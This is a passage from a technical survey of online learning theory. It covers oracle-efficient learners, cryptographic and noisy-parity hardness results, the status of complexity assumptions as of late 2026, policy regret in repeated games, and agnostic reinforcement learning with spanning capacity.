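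1. It extends every labeling on its list by a 0 and by a 1.
2. It asks the oracle about each extended labeling and drops those that no policy in the class could produce.
3. It also drops labelings on which a simpler learner, designed for data that some policy fits perfectly, would have exceeded its guaranteed number of mistakes.
4. It predicts by a weighted vote of the labelings that remain.

For three inputs in increasing order, threshold rules can produce only four of the eight possible labelings: 000, 001, 011 and 111. In general, a class with VC dimension *d* can produce at most on the order of *t*ᵈ labelings of *t* inputs, so the learner makes on the order of *T*^(*d*+1) calls over *T* rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, it makes about a million calls for *d* = 1 and 83 billion for *d* = 3. Earlier methods needed *T* raised to a power that grew exponentially with the Littlestone dimension.

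The regret grows with √*T*, apart from logarithms, which is nearly the best possible dependence on *T*. But it also contains a factor exponential in the Littlestone dimension, *L*. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025), an earlier paper by the same authors, shows that a learner that knows the class only through an oracle cannot avoid such a factor. Even if some policy fits the data perfectly, this learner can be forced to make on the order of 2ᴸ mistakes, while a learner that knows the class never has to make more than *L*.

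The learner can make fewer calls by examining only a sample of the rounds, but its regret rises. For VC dimension 1 and a million rounds, calls fall from the order of 10^12 to 10^9, while regret rises from the order of 1,000 to about 32,000 (ignoring constants and logarithms).

Attias and colleagues also prove that if a learner makes *Q* oracle calls and *Q* grows more slowly than √*T*, its regret is at least of order *T*/*Q*, even with the stronger oracle that returns the best policy. In their proof, the inputs belong to hidden blocks, and each policy predicts 1 on a single block and 0 elsewhere. The adversary shows inputs from two blocks, one labeled 1 and the other 0. Without a call, the learner can't tell which block a new input belongs to, so it is wrong half the time. After each call, the adversary switches to two new blocks.

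The learner thus makes at least (*T* − *Q*)/2 mistakes on average. The best policy in hindsight picks the block with the most 1s and avoids at least a 1/(*Q* + 1) share of the roughly *T*/2 mistakes that always predicting 0 would make. The difference is at least

$$\frac{T}{2(Q+1)} - \frac{Q}{2}$$

With a million rounds and 100 calls, the regret is at least about 4,900. A wide gap remains between this limit and the number of calls the algorithm makes, and Attias and colleagues expect that closing it will take fundamentally new ideas.

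### What the oracle hides when the class is all short programs

These results help little with the class of all programs of up to ℓ bits. Its VC dimension is nearly ℓ, because a program can contain a table with the labels of almost ℓ inputs. The bound of *T*^(*d*+1) calls is larger than the number of programs. The learner never keeps more labelings than there are programs, but it isn't guaranteed to keep many fewer, so it may save nothing compared with Hedge.

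The lower bounds do not rule out an efficient learner for this class. They apply to losses or classes that the learner can examine only through lookups and oracle calls, whereas it can read the code of a short program. Ruling out every efficient method would require cryptographic assumptions.

The larger difficulty is implementing the oracle. For short programs, it has to find the program of at most ℓ bits that makes the fewest errors on the data within the time limit. Checking one candidate only requires running it, but trying them all takes the same work as Hedge. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time oracle exists, because it can build the best program bit by bit. Otherwise, one that works on all data is unlikely to exist, because Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding a short, efficient program that fits given examples is NP-hard under randomized reductions. Even for parity rules, for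 which 100 noise terms are enough, finding the rule that best fits noisy labels is NP-hard.

An oracle-efficient learner is therefore useful mainly when a good search method already exists. Dudík and colleagues make this argument for auctions. No known algorithm finds the best prices in polynomial time in every case, but commercial integer-programming software often finds them quickly.

A search method that comes close to the best policy may not be good enough. If the oracle is accurate to within ε, the regret bound of Dudík and colleagues grows by ε*T*, so they set ε to 1/√*T*. Over a million rounds, the oracle's answer must then be within 0.001 of the best total reward, which is far stricter than 0.001 per round. Kalai and Vempala likewise found that, in general, approximate answers give a useful guarantee only if they are extremely close to optimal.

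*Paper 1 Quiz* (2008), a university course quiz on their work, gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose there are 99 policies and 10,000 rounds. All the policies lose 1 per round for the first 100 rounds. After that, each policy in turn loses 1 per round for 100 rounds while the others lose nothing. In every round, an oracle could return the policy that is about to lose, and that policy's total loss so far would never be more than twice the leader's. The learner would lose 10,000 in total, while every fixed policy would lose 200.

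Gradient descent, which improves a model's parameters in small steps, is the obvious substitute for the oracle. Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that it achieves low regret without an oracle if the losses are convex in the parameters, so that every local minimum is a global one. For non-convex losses, Hazan and Koren show that reaching low average regret can take time exponential in the number of parameters, even with a perfect oracle for past data. This is a worst-case result, so typical neural networks may be easier to train.

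Voitovych and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent routinely solves such fitting problems in practice, at least approximately. But nobody has proved that it finds the best network on arbitrary data, let alone the best short program, and the training loss doesn't show how much lower the best possible loss is. Gradient descent also fails on some known problems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah showed in 2017 that when the correct labels follow a random parity rule on many bits, the gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter. Linear algebra finds that rule easily if the labels have no noise.

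Practical training also differs from Follow the Perturbed Leader, which refits a model to the whole history in every round, with new noise each time. Designers who use gradient descent can still run any particular program on the recorded inputs and calculate the learner's regret against it, but this doesn't bound the regret against programs they didn't try.

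## Checking whether efficient prediction can achieve low regret

A prediction problem has a computational-statistical gap if a modest amount of data is enough to predict well but no efficient program can predict well from that data. There may be such a gap for short programs, since Hedge needs few rounds but has to run every program. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) describes the same pattern in learning from random examples, where about log *N* examples are enough to choose well among *N* rules but the obvious search takes time proportional to *N*.

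A slow search doesn't prove that there is a gap, because a faster method may exist. Linear algebra, for instance, finds a parity rule from noiseless examples without trying every rule. To test a proposed comparison class for a gap, a designer can take these steps:

1. Calculate the regret of a learner with unlimited computing time.
2. Look for an efficient learner that comes close, including one whose predictions don't match any single policy in the class.
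3. If none turns up, look for a reduction, which is a way to turn any efficient low-regret learner into a solution to a problem that experts believe is hard.
4. Check that the reduction applies to the inputs, noise and feedback that the learner will meet.

### The pseudorandom-function argument

The class of all short, fast programs fails this test if pseudorandom functions exist. A pseudorandom function family has one function *F*ₖ for each key *k*. Anyone who knows the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient program can tell *F*ₖ from a function *R* whose outputs are independent coin tosses, even if the program chooses the inputs. Formally, for every efficient program *D*,

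$$\left|\Pr[D^{F_k} = 1] - \Pr[D^{R} = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where *k* and *R* are random, the superscript marks the function that *D* can look up, and ε is negligible.

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 how to build such functions from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Suppose the generator turns 128 bits into 256. To compute *F*ₖ on a 20-bit input, we start with the key as the current string. For each input bit, we apply the generator to the current string and keep the left half of the result if the bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. The first bit of the final string is the output. Each of the roughly one million possible inputs takes twenty generator calls.

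Now suppose an environment chooses a random 128-bit key *k* and presents a million distinct inputs in turn. For each input *x*, the learner predicts *F*ₖ(*x*) and then sees the correct bit.

| Predictor | Mistakes in a million rounds | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| A short program that contains the key | 0 | 20 generator calls per round |
| The halving method | At most 128 | About 3.4 × 10^38 keys to check |
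| Any efficient learner | About 500,000 | Too little to search the keys |

The halving method keeps a list of all the keys that fit the outcomes so far and predicts with the majority of them. The list starts with 2^128 keys, and each mistake removes at least half of those remaining, so the method makes at most 128 mistakes. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (Foster, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that halving is inefficient because it has to maintain this list explicitly.

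An efficient learner predicts the labels no better than a coin toss. Suppose first that the labels come from the random function *R*. The inputs are all different, so each label is a new coin toss and the learner is wrong half the time on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, its chance of making at most 490,000 mistakes is below 10^-86.

Suppose an efficient learner had a 1% chance of making at most 490,000 mistakes on *F*ₖ. Another program could then test an unknown function by running the learner on it and counting the mistakes. It would count that few 1% of the time for *F*ₖ and almost never for *R*, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

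The efficient learner's regret is therefore about half the number of rounds. The same argument works for keys of any length *n* and any number of rounds polynomial in *n*. If pseudorandom functions exist, no strongly feasible learner can compete with all short, fast programs.

This result doesn't contradict the earlier bounds for learners that run every short program. Those learners eventually try every 128-bit key, but the bound allows about 2^128 mistakes before they do. The pseudorandom-function argument rules out an efficient learner whose guarantee becomes useful after a number of rounds polynomial in the program's length.

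Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended cryptographic hardness results to much simpler classes, in work published in full in 1994. If certain cryptographic problems are hard, such as breaking RSA encryption, no efficient learner can predict noticeably better than chance for all small logical formulas or all small finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states). Their argument uses encrypted messages as examples, each labeled with one bit of the original message. Anyone can make such examples with the public key, so they give an attacker no new information. A learner that could predict the label of a new encrypted message would therefore break the encryption.

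### Learning parity with noise

For some classes, label errors alone make an easy problem hard. In learning parity with noise, each example is a random input of, say, 1,000 bits, labeled with the parity of a hidden subset of those bits. Noise flips each label with probability 10%. The task is to find the hidden subset.

Without noise, each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. A learner can solve the equations efficiently and makes at most 1,000 mistakes, because it guesses only when the earlier equations don't determine the answer. With noise, about 2,500 examples are still almost certain to determine the correct rule, but solving the equations no longer finds it. A label is right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, a difference of 0.8. If the learner adds *t* equations together, the difference for the sum shrinks to 0.8*ᵗ*. Ordinary elimination adds hundreds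 of equations, and for 500 of them the difference is about 3 × 10^-49.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a way to add far fewer equations. Their algorithm, which *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) also summarizes, works as follows for 1,000 bits:

1. It divides the input bits into eight blocks of 125 bits.
2. It groups the examples whose inputs agree on the last block.
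3. In each group, it adds one example to all the others, which turns their last block into zeros.
4. It repeats this for six more blocks, so that only the first block can contain ones.

Each remaining equation is a sum of only 128 examples. The learner can then search for the selected bits in the first block alone. But there are 2^125 possible groups in each pass, and the algorithm discards one example per group, so it needs about 3 × 10^38 examples. This still improves greatly on trying all 2^1000 rules, or on repeatedly drawing 1,000 examples until none contains an error, which takes about 6 × 10^45 attempts.

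In general, the algorithm needs 2^Θ(*n*/log *n*) examples and about as much time, where Θ means "up to constant factors". This is still the best known running time for a constant noise rate, and it grows faster than any polynomial.

An efficient agnostic learner for parity rules would solve this problem. If its average regret on the noisy data were 0.01 per round, it would be wrong 11% of the time, because the hidden rule disagrees with 10% of the labels. Its error rate is 0.1 + 0.8*d*, where *d* is the share of inputs on which its prediction differs from the hidden rule's, so *d* would be only 0.0125.

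To find out whether the rule selects a particular bit, one can stop the learner at a random round and compare its predictions on a random input and on the same input with that bit flipped. The correct answers differ if the rule selects the bit and match otherwise. The probability that at least one of the two predictions is wrong is at most 2.5%. Taking a majority vote over many random inputs for each bit reveals the whole rule.

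Voting rules, which predict 1 if more than half of a chosen set of bits are 1, are also hard to learn agnostically. If a parity rule selects 101 bits, the voting rule on those bits agrees with it on about 54% of inputs. With 1,001 bits, they agree about 51.3% of the time, or 51.0% if noise flips 10% of the parity labels. A learner with low enough regret against voting rules would therefore predict noisy parities slightly better than chance, which no efficient learner can do if learning parity with noise is hard.

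### Learning from random examples and learning online

Threshold rules are easy to learn from random examples but not online, where an adversary chooses the inputs. Blum proved in 1994 that limited computing time can also make online learning harder than learning from random examples, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

Blum's class uses a very long sequence of strings, each with a label. Given any string in the sequence, a program can quickly compute all the later strings and their labels. It can't compute the string's own label or anything earlier in the sequence.

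A learner that has seen 1,000 random examples can use the one that comes earliest in the sequence to predict the label of every later string. A new random example comes before all 1,000 with probability at most 1/1,001, so the learner is almost always right. An online adversary can instead present the strings from last to first. Every new string then comes before all those the learner has seen, and an efficient learner is wrong about half the time. A program that contains the first string of the sequence is still always right.

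Good results on random test data are therefore not enough to support a regret bound for arbitrary inputs. Foster and colleagues study whether a learner can turn a guarantee for random data into one for arbitrary inputs if, in each round, it receives a model that fits the past data well. With unlimited computing time it can, and its total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. But under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time method works in general. A learner that uses only the newest model can fail even with unlimited computing time, which is a warning for anyone who retrains a model and deploys only the latest version.

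Foster and colleagues also find an exception. If the models estimate the probability of each outcome and the learner's error is measured as the distance between its estimates and the true probabilities, the conversion is computationally no harder than learning online directly from the data.

### Proper and improper learning

A proper learner has to output a member of the comparison class. Regret depends only on the learner's predictions, so proving that proper learning is hard does not rule out low regret for an improper learner, which can predict by any means.

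Consider rules that predict 1 if at least one of three conditions holds. Each condition requires certain bits to have certain values, for example "bit 3 is 1 and bit 8 is 0". Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that finding three conditions that fit given examples is NP-hard. But an efficient improper learner can still predict well:

1. It lists every statement that joins up to three simple claims with "or", such as "bit 3 is 1 or bit 5 is 0 or bit 9 is 1".
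2. It predicts 1 if all the statements on the list are true of the input, and 0 otherwise.
3. When the correct label is 1, it removes every statement that was false.

This works because a rule with three conditions is equivalent to a set of these statements. Each statement combines one claim from every condition, and the rule predicts 1 exactly when all the statements in the set are true. The learner never removes a statement in that set, so it never predicts 1 when the label is 0. After every mistake, it removes at least one statement outside the set.

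For 100 input bits, the list starts with about 1.3 million statements, so the improper learner makes at most that many mistakes. The halving method would make at most 475, but it would have to consider about 10^143 combinations of conditions. The improper learner needs more data but far less computing time.

Hirahara's hardness result for short programs is also about proper learning, so predicting well without finding such a program could still be possible. The pseudorandom-function argument rules this out, because it counts only mistakes and doesn't require the learner to output a program.

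### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

Nobody has proved the assumptions behind these arguments. A proof that efficient learners cannot compete with short, fast programs would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a polynomial-time program could estimate how many of the remaining candidates predict 1 and use that to run an approximate version of halving. The converse does not hold. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explains in *Every call* (2026) that P ≠ NP is necessary for secure cryptography but not sufficient.

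| Assumption | What depends on it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Pseudorandom functions and Blum's separation | Unproved, and would imply P ≠ NP |
| RSA is hard to break | One version of Kearns and Valiant's results | No public break by an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer could break it |
| Learning parity with noise is hard | Hardness of agnostic learning for parity and voting rules | Unproved, with no known polynomial-time algorithm |
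| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Many precise lower bounds on running time | Refuted in October 2026 |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with up to three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs time 2^(ε*n*) for some constant ε > 0. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with a running time of

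$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

This is still far from polynomial. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to assuming that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. They show that many lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. The new algorithms are also impractical. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) calculates that, for formulas with a bounded ratio of conditions to variables, the running time from one of OpenAI's proofs is less than 2*ⁿ* only if the formula's size is a number with more than 300 million digits.

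*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists two other refutations from the same month, one of a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and one of a conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero. The conjecture was that 3SUM takes about *n*² time, but Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams solved it in about *n*^1.9992. These refutations are a reason for caution about unproved assumptions, but the refuted hypotheses were precise claims about running times, while the arguments against efficient learners only need the running time to grow faster than every polynomial.

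Some other hardness results for learning, including results for small neural networks, rely on lattice problems, which also underlie many of the new encryption standards. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattice problems in time *n*^(*O*(log *n*)) when one parameter is fixed, which is much faster than exponential but not polynomial. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers, and Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Separate work based on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has produced slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers.

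More results may follow. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that no AI company had publicly announced breaking RSA.

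Breaking a particular system would invalidate the hardness results that rely on it. The general argument against strongly feasible learners needs only one secure pseudorandom function family, so it would still hold unless every candidate family were broken.

### Ways to make efficient learning possible

A designer can often avoid a hardness result by accepting a weaker guarantee, most simply by restricting the comparison class. Only 161,700 parity rules select exactly three of 100 bits, so Hedge can run them all, even when the labels are noisy. Kosoy's algorithms for repetitive sequences also restrict the class. But the restricted class may leave out useful policies.

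Favorable inputs can also help. If the inputs are uniformly random, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn voting rules agnostically to within any fixed error ε. The exponent of its running time grows as ε shrinks, so this doesn't contradict the argument from noisy parity, which needs an error of about 1/√*n*. Random inputs are not enough for every class, since learning parity with noise already uses uniformly random inputs. Such inputs are the most favorable case for the smoothed learners described earlier, but those learners still need an oracle, which would have to fit noisy parities.

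Queries, which let the learner choose inputs and see their labels, make some hard problems easy. For noisy parity, the learner can ask for the labels of a random input and of the same input with one bit flipped. Comparing the two labels shows whether the rule depends on that bit, unless noise flips exactly one of them, which happens 18% of the time. With 101 such pairs for each of 1,000 bits, or about 200,000 queries, the learner can almost certainly find the rule. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that queries also make finite automata efficiently learnable if the learner receives counterexamples to its wrong guesses. But many learners can't choose their inputs, and queries don't help with pseudorandom functions, which look random even to a program that chooses the inputs.

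More data can sometimes replace computing time, as in the example with three conditions. Noisy parity shows a similar tradeoff on a much larger scale. Vadim Lyubashevsky's 2005 algorithm needs only slightly more than *n* examples but takes longer than Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's, with a running time of 2^(*O*(*n*/log log *n*)). But no polynomial number of examples lets an efficient learner predict a pseudorandom function better than chance.

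### Inputs from an efficient source

The standard theory of learning from random examples requires a learner to succeed on every distribution of inputs, including those that no efficient program could produce. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, find that some hard classes become easy to learn if the inputs come from an efficient sampler.

Their construction uses an "evasive set" of strings. A program can quickly check whether a given string belongs to the set, but an efficient sampler almost never outputs a member, apart from a limited number that it can store in its code and repeat. A sampler of a million gates, for example, has room for about 10,000 strings of 100 bits.

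Each rule in the hard class labels the members of a very large evasive set with a pseudorandom function and all other strings 0. If the inputs can come from any distribution, they may be random members of the set, and an efficient learner can't predict their labels. If an efficient sampler generates the inputs, a simple learner succeeds by memorizing the labels it has seen and predicting 0 for every new string. It errs only when a new member of the set appears, which soon becomes rare.

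This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that there are large evasive sets whose members are easy to recognize. Like one-way functions, such sets can exist only if P ≠ NP. Blanc and colleagues prove that these sets exist if all programs can consult a shared random function, which supports the second assumption but does not prove it.

Without either assumption, they prove a similar result for rules that may be very complex to compute. One such class has an exponentially large VC dimension, so learning it under arbitrary distributions takes exponentially many examples. But a polynomial-time learner succeeds when the inputs come from an efficient sampler. For inputs of *n* bits, some classes are easy to learn when the sampler has *s* gates but require exponentially many examples when it has about *n* log *s* times as many gates.

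Blanc and colleagues extend their results to online learning against an efficient adversary. A designer who can assume that the environment generates its inputs efficiently may therefore be able to prove a better bound for some classes. The assumption doesn't help with the class of all short, fast programs. In the example with the 128-bit key, the inputs can be the numbers from 1 to a million, which are easy to generate.

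## Comparing policies whose actions change the future

The guarantees for prediction assume that the learner's guesses don't affect later outcomes. Actions often do, as when an opponent retaliates or a robot moves to another room. Ordinary regret then scores each competitor on the history that the learner's actions produced, even though the competitor's own actions might have led to a different one.

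### Ordinary regret and policy regret

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) write the loss in round *t* as a function *f*ₜ of all the actions so far. If the learner chooses *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, its ordinary regret against the policy of always playing *y* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_{t-1},y)\right]$$

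The second term describes an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to the learner's real actions even though the learner plays *y* instead. Policy regret replaces this term with *f*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*), the loss if the learner had played *y* from the start. The two measures are equal if the loss depends only on the current action.

They differ sharply in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player earns 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, as in an example from *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026). Suppose also that a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 and the cooperator earns nothing. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous action. The comparison class contains two policies, always cooperate and always defect.

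| Learner | Reward over 100 rounds | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Always defects | 20.8 | 0 | 39.2 |

If the learner always cooperates, so does the opponent, and the learner earns 60. Defecting against the opponent's recorded moves would have earned 100, so the ordinary regret is 40. But a learner that actually defected would have provoked retaliation and earned only 20.8. Minimizing ordinary regret therefore leads to the worse policy.

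*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. The cooperating learner in the table shows that it need not. Arora and colleagues add that a learner can achieve low ordinary regret by harming its competitors' scores. If some action makes the environment impose the maximum loss in the next round whatever the learner does, a learner that repeats that action forever has low ordinary regret, because all its competitors appear to lose just as much.

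### Opponents with limited memory

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment whose losses depend only on the first action. Let *y* be the action the learner is most likely to choose first. If the learner chooses *y* first, it loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. With two possible actions, the learner chooses *y* first with probability at least 1/2, so its expected total loss is at least (*T* − 1)/2. Always playing the other action would have given zero loss. The learner's ordinary regret is zero because later actions don't affect the losses.

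Low policy regret becomes possible if the loss depends only on the current action and the previous *m* actions. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm with low ordinary regret and make it repeat each chosen action for a block of τ rounds, where τ is greater than *m*. The algorithm then receives the average loss of the block as if it were the loss of a single round. Only the first *m* rounds of a block can still reflect earlier actions. If the original algorithm's regret over *J* rounds is at most *R*(*J*), the policy regret is at most

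$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

The first term grows with τ because the algorithm makes fewer decisions. The second covers the *m* distorted rounds in each block, and the third covers an incomplete last block.

For a fixed number of actions, the best block length gives policy regret of order *T*^(2/3). Suppose there are two actions, *m* is 1 and the game lasts a million rounds. EXP3, a standard algorithm for learners that see only the loss of the action they chose, has ordinary regret of at most about 3,100. With blocks of 74 rounds, the bound on its policy regret is about 40,400, or 4% of the rounds. This bound is low enough for EXP3 to learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat, which remembers only one round.

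The competitors in this result repeat a single action, but efficient policies can react to what they observe. Liu and colleagues allow competitors that react to the history and change over time. They point out that an early action can affect play long after *m* rounds, even if every player has a short memory. For example, if two tit-for-tat players cooperate and one defects once by mistake, they take turns defecting forever.

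Liu and colleagues prove that when actions change the future, sublinear regret requires limits on the memory of both the opponents and the competitors, and on how much a competitor's strategy changes over time. Even with these limits, finding the best strategy is a non-convex problem, and one of their algorithms assumes an optimization oracle.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) improves the growth rate to about √*T* for games with hidden information and proves that no learner can have a better rate. The opponent may react to the learner's last *m* policies, but its reaction must change gradually as those policies change. The bound also grows with the length of each game and the complexity of the possible environments and opponents.

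### Following strategies for longer and longer stretches

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, designed a learner that competes with all computable strategies at once. Each strategy is a program, with the same weight of 2^(−*L*) for *L* bits as before. In phase *t*, the learner does the following:

1. With probability *t*^(−1/4), it explores by picking a strategy at random, with probability proportional to the strategy's weight.
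2. Otherwise, it picks a strategy with Follow the Perturbed Leader, using estimated losses and a penalty for long programs.
3. It follows the chosen strategy for *t*^(1/16) rounds, rounded down.
4. If it was exploring, it divides the loss it suffered by the probability of exploring that strategy and adds the result to the strategy's estimated total.

The division in step 4 makes the estimates right on average, although the learner sees only the losses of the strategies it follows. The growing stretches in step 3 let it notice delayed effects. As Poland and Hutter explain in a companion paper, *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (2005), a learner has to try cooperation for at least two rounds to see its advantage against tit-for-tat. With the rewards from the earlier example, the totals for one stretch are as follows:

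| Length of stretch | Opponent's first move | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | Cooperate | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 round | Defect | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 rounds | Cooperate | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 rounds | Defect | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 rounds | Cooperate | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 rounds | Defect | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Although defecting is always better over one round, cooperating is always better over three. But the learner's stretches don't reach three rounds until phase 43,046,721, after about 86 million rounds.

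The regret against a program of *L* bits is at most of order

$$2^{22L} + L\,T^{9/10}$$

The average regret therefore tends to zero for every computable strategy, but slowly. The second term, divided by *T*, shrinks like *T*^(−1/10). Ignoring constants, it falls to 0.1 after 10^10 rounds and to 0.01 after 10^20. The first term is about 10^66 for a program of only 10 bits, partly because the learner ignores such a program until phase 2^160. Poland and Hutter can improve the rate to nearly *T*^(−1/3), but this makes the first term even larger.

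They consider the bounds irrelevant in practice except for small sets of strategies. A good strategy for a moderately complex task might take 500 bits, and its weight of 2^(−500) is practically zero. Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Hedge's regret grows with the square root of the *logarithm* of the number of strategies, but if the learner sees only the losses of its own choices, the worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number itself.

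Poland and Hutter suggest giving each program a computation limit that grows with time t, such as 2ᵗ steps. The learner is then computable and still has low regret against all strategies with limited computing time.

The guarantee is also limited because it scores each strategy on the history that the learner actually produced. Only in this sense does the learner do almost as well as any computable strategy. Poland and Hutter give the example of an agent that stays in heaven as long as it prays and goes to hell forever if it curses once. The learner eventually tries cursing. From then on, every strategy loses just as much, so the learner's regret stays low.

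The guarantee is most useful when a strategy can repair earlier mistakes. Poland and Hutter prove that the learner's average performance becomes optimal in the long run in certain Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The condition is that some computable strategy can bring the environment into an ideal course of states within a fixed number of steps. Tit-for-tat meets this condition because it resumes cooperating after the other player cooperates once.

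Being able to recover eventually is not enough. Suppose an agent in hell at time *t* can return to heaven only by praying for *t* rounds in a row. The learner keeps interrupting its prayers to explore and almost surely ends up in hell for good.

### Rewards that only trial and error can find

Learning can be exponentially slow even if the learner can restart after every mistake. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* gives the standard example, a binary tree of depth *H* with a reward at one leaf. In each trial, the learner chooses left or right *H* times and sees whether the leaf it reaches has the reward. The comparison class contains all fixed sequences of choices.

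For *H* = 20, there are 1,048,576 sequences. The base-2 logarithm of this number is only 20, so Hedge's regret bound would be small. But Hedge needs every competitor's loss in each round, and a trial reveals the reward of only one leaf. Finding the reward takes about 524,000 trials on average. More computing time doesn't help, because the data doesn't show which untried leaf has the reward.

A program can contain a fixed sequence of actions, so the programs of up to ℓ bits include on the order of 2^ℓ such sequences. In a tree of matching depth, competing with all of them takes a number of trials exponential in ℓ. Unlike the pseudorandom-function argument, this result applies to every learner and needs no unproved assumption.

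Kosoy's password game shows that a short description of the environment doesn't guarantee fast learning either. The agent types an *n*-bit password one bit at a time. A wrong password sends it back to the start. The correct one takes it to a state where it earns a reward of 1 per step and can stay as long as it likes. Learning a random password takes about 2ⁿ steps.

Nothing in this game is irreversible, and the environment is simple. With a 40-bit password, its description needs little more than 40 bits, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in fewer than 80 steps. Over 10 billion steps, the learner has time for only 250 million attempts, which gives it a 0.02% chance of finding the password. Its regret against an agent that knows the password is almost certainly close to 10 billion. This is far above the regret bound one might hope for, which would be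 polynomial in both the description length and the number of steps between states, and sublinear in *T*. The product of those two numbers and √*T*, for example, is about 320 million.

### Agnostic policy learning and spanning capacity

Agnostic policy learning extends agnostic learning from predictions to actions, with a class Π of policies as competitors. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study it for episodes of *H* steps with a total reward between 0 and 1. If *V*(π) is the expected reward of policy π in one episode, the learner must find a policy π̂ such that, with high probability,

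$$V(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi} V(\pi) - \varepsilon$$

If the learner succeeds after *n* episodes and then follows π̂, its expected regret over *T* episodes is at most *n* + ε*T*.

Three simple methods work for any class. The learner can try each policy in turn, which takes about |Π|/ε² episodes. It can learn the best action in every state, which takes about *HSA*/ε² episodes for *S* states and *A* actions. Or it can act at random and evaluate each policy on the episodes in which the random actions match it, which takes about *A*^*H*/ε² episodes. For some classes, no method needs far fewer episodes than the fastest of these.

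Other classes are far easier, and Jia and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call spanning capacity. A class's spanning capacity is the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies, taken together, can reach at any one step of any environment without randomness.

The spanning capacity of fixed action sequences in the binary tree is 2^*H*. Another class consists of policies that take action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. There may be billions of these policies, but each can leave the path of constant zeros only once, at one of *H* steps, so the spanning capacity of the class is *H* + 1, or 21 for *H* = 20. If each policy may have up to ℓ exceptional states, the capacity grows like *H*^ℓ.

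Spanning capacity, *C*, determines how much data a learner needs if it has a simulator that can show the result of any action in any state. Jia and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least about *C*/ε² samples, because the reward could be behind any of the *C* state-action pairs. About *HC* log|Π|/ε² samples are enough if the learner builds trees of simulated futures and evaluates every policy on the same trees. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this method from an older algorithm, TrajectoryTree.

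Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not enough. Jia and colleagues construct an environment that randomly presents one of 2^(2*H*) combination locks in each episode. A lock gives useful feedback only after *H* correct actions, and solving it takes many attempts. For *H* = 20 there are about a trillion locks, so the chance of meeting any lock twice in 10,000 episodes is less than 0.005%. A learner with a simulator can return to the same lock any number of times.

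Jia and colleagues also give an efficient learner for classes that have both a small spanning capacity and a "sunflower" structure, neither of which is enough alone. In a class with sunflower structure, every policy behaves like one of a few core policies unless it passes through a small set of states specific to that policy, so data from the core policies help to evaluate the whole class.

### Resets and good starting states

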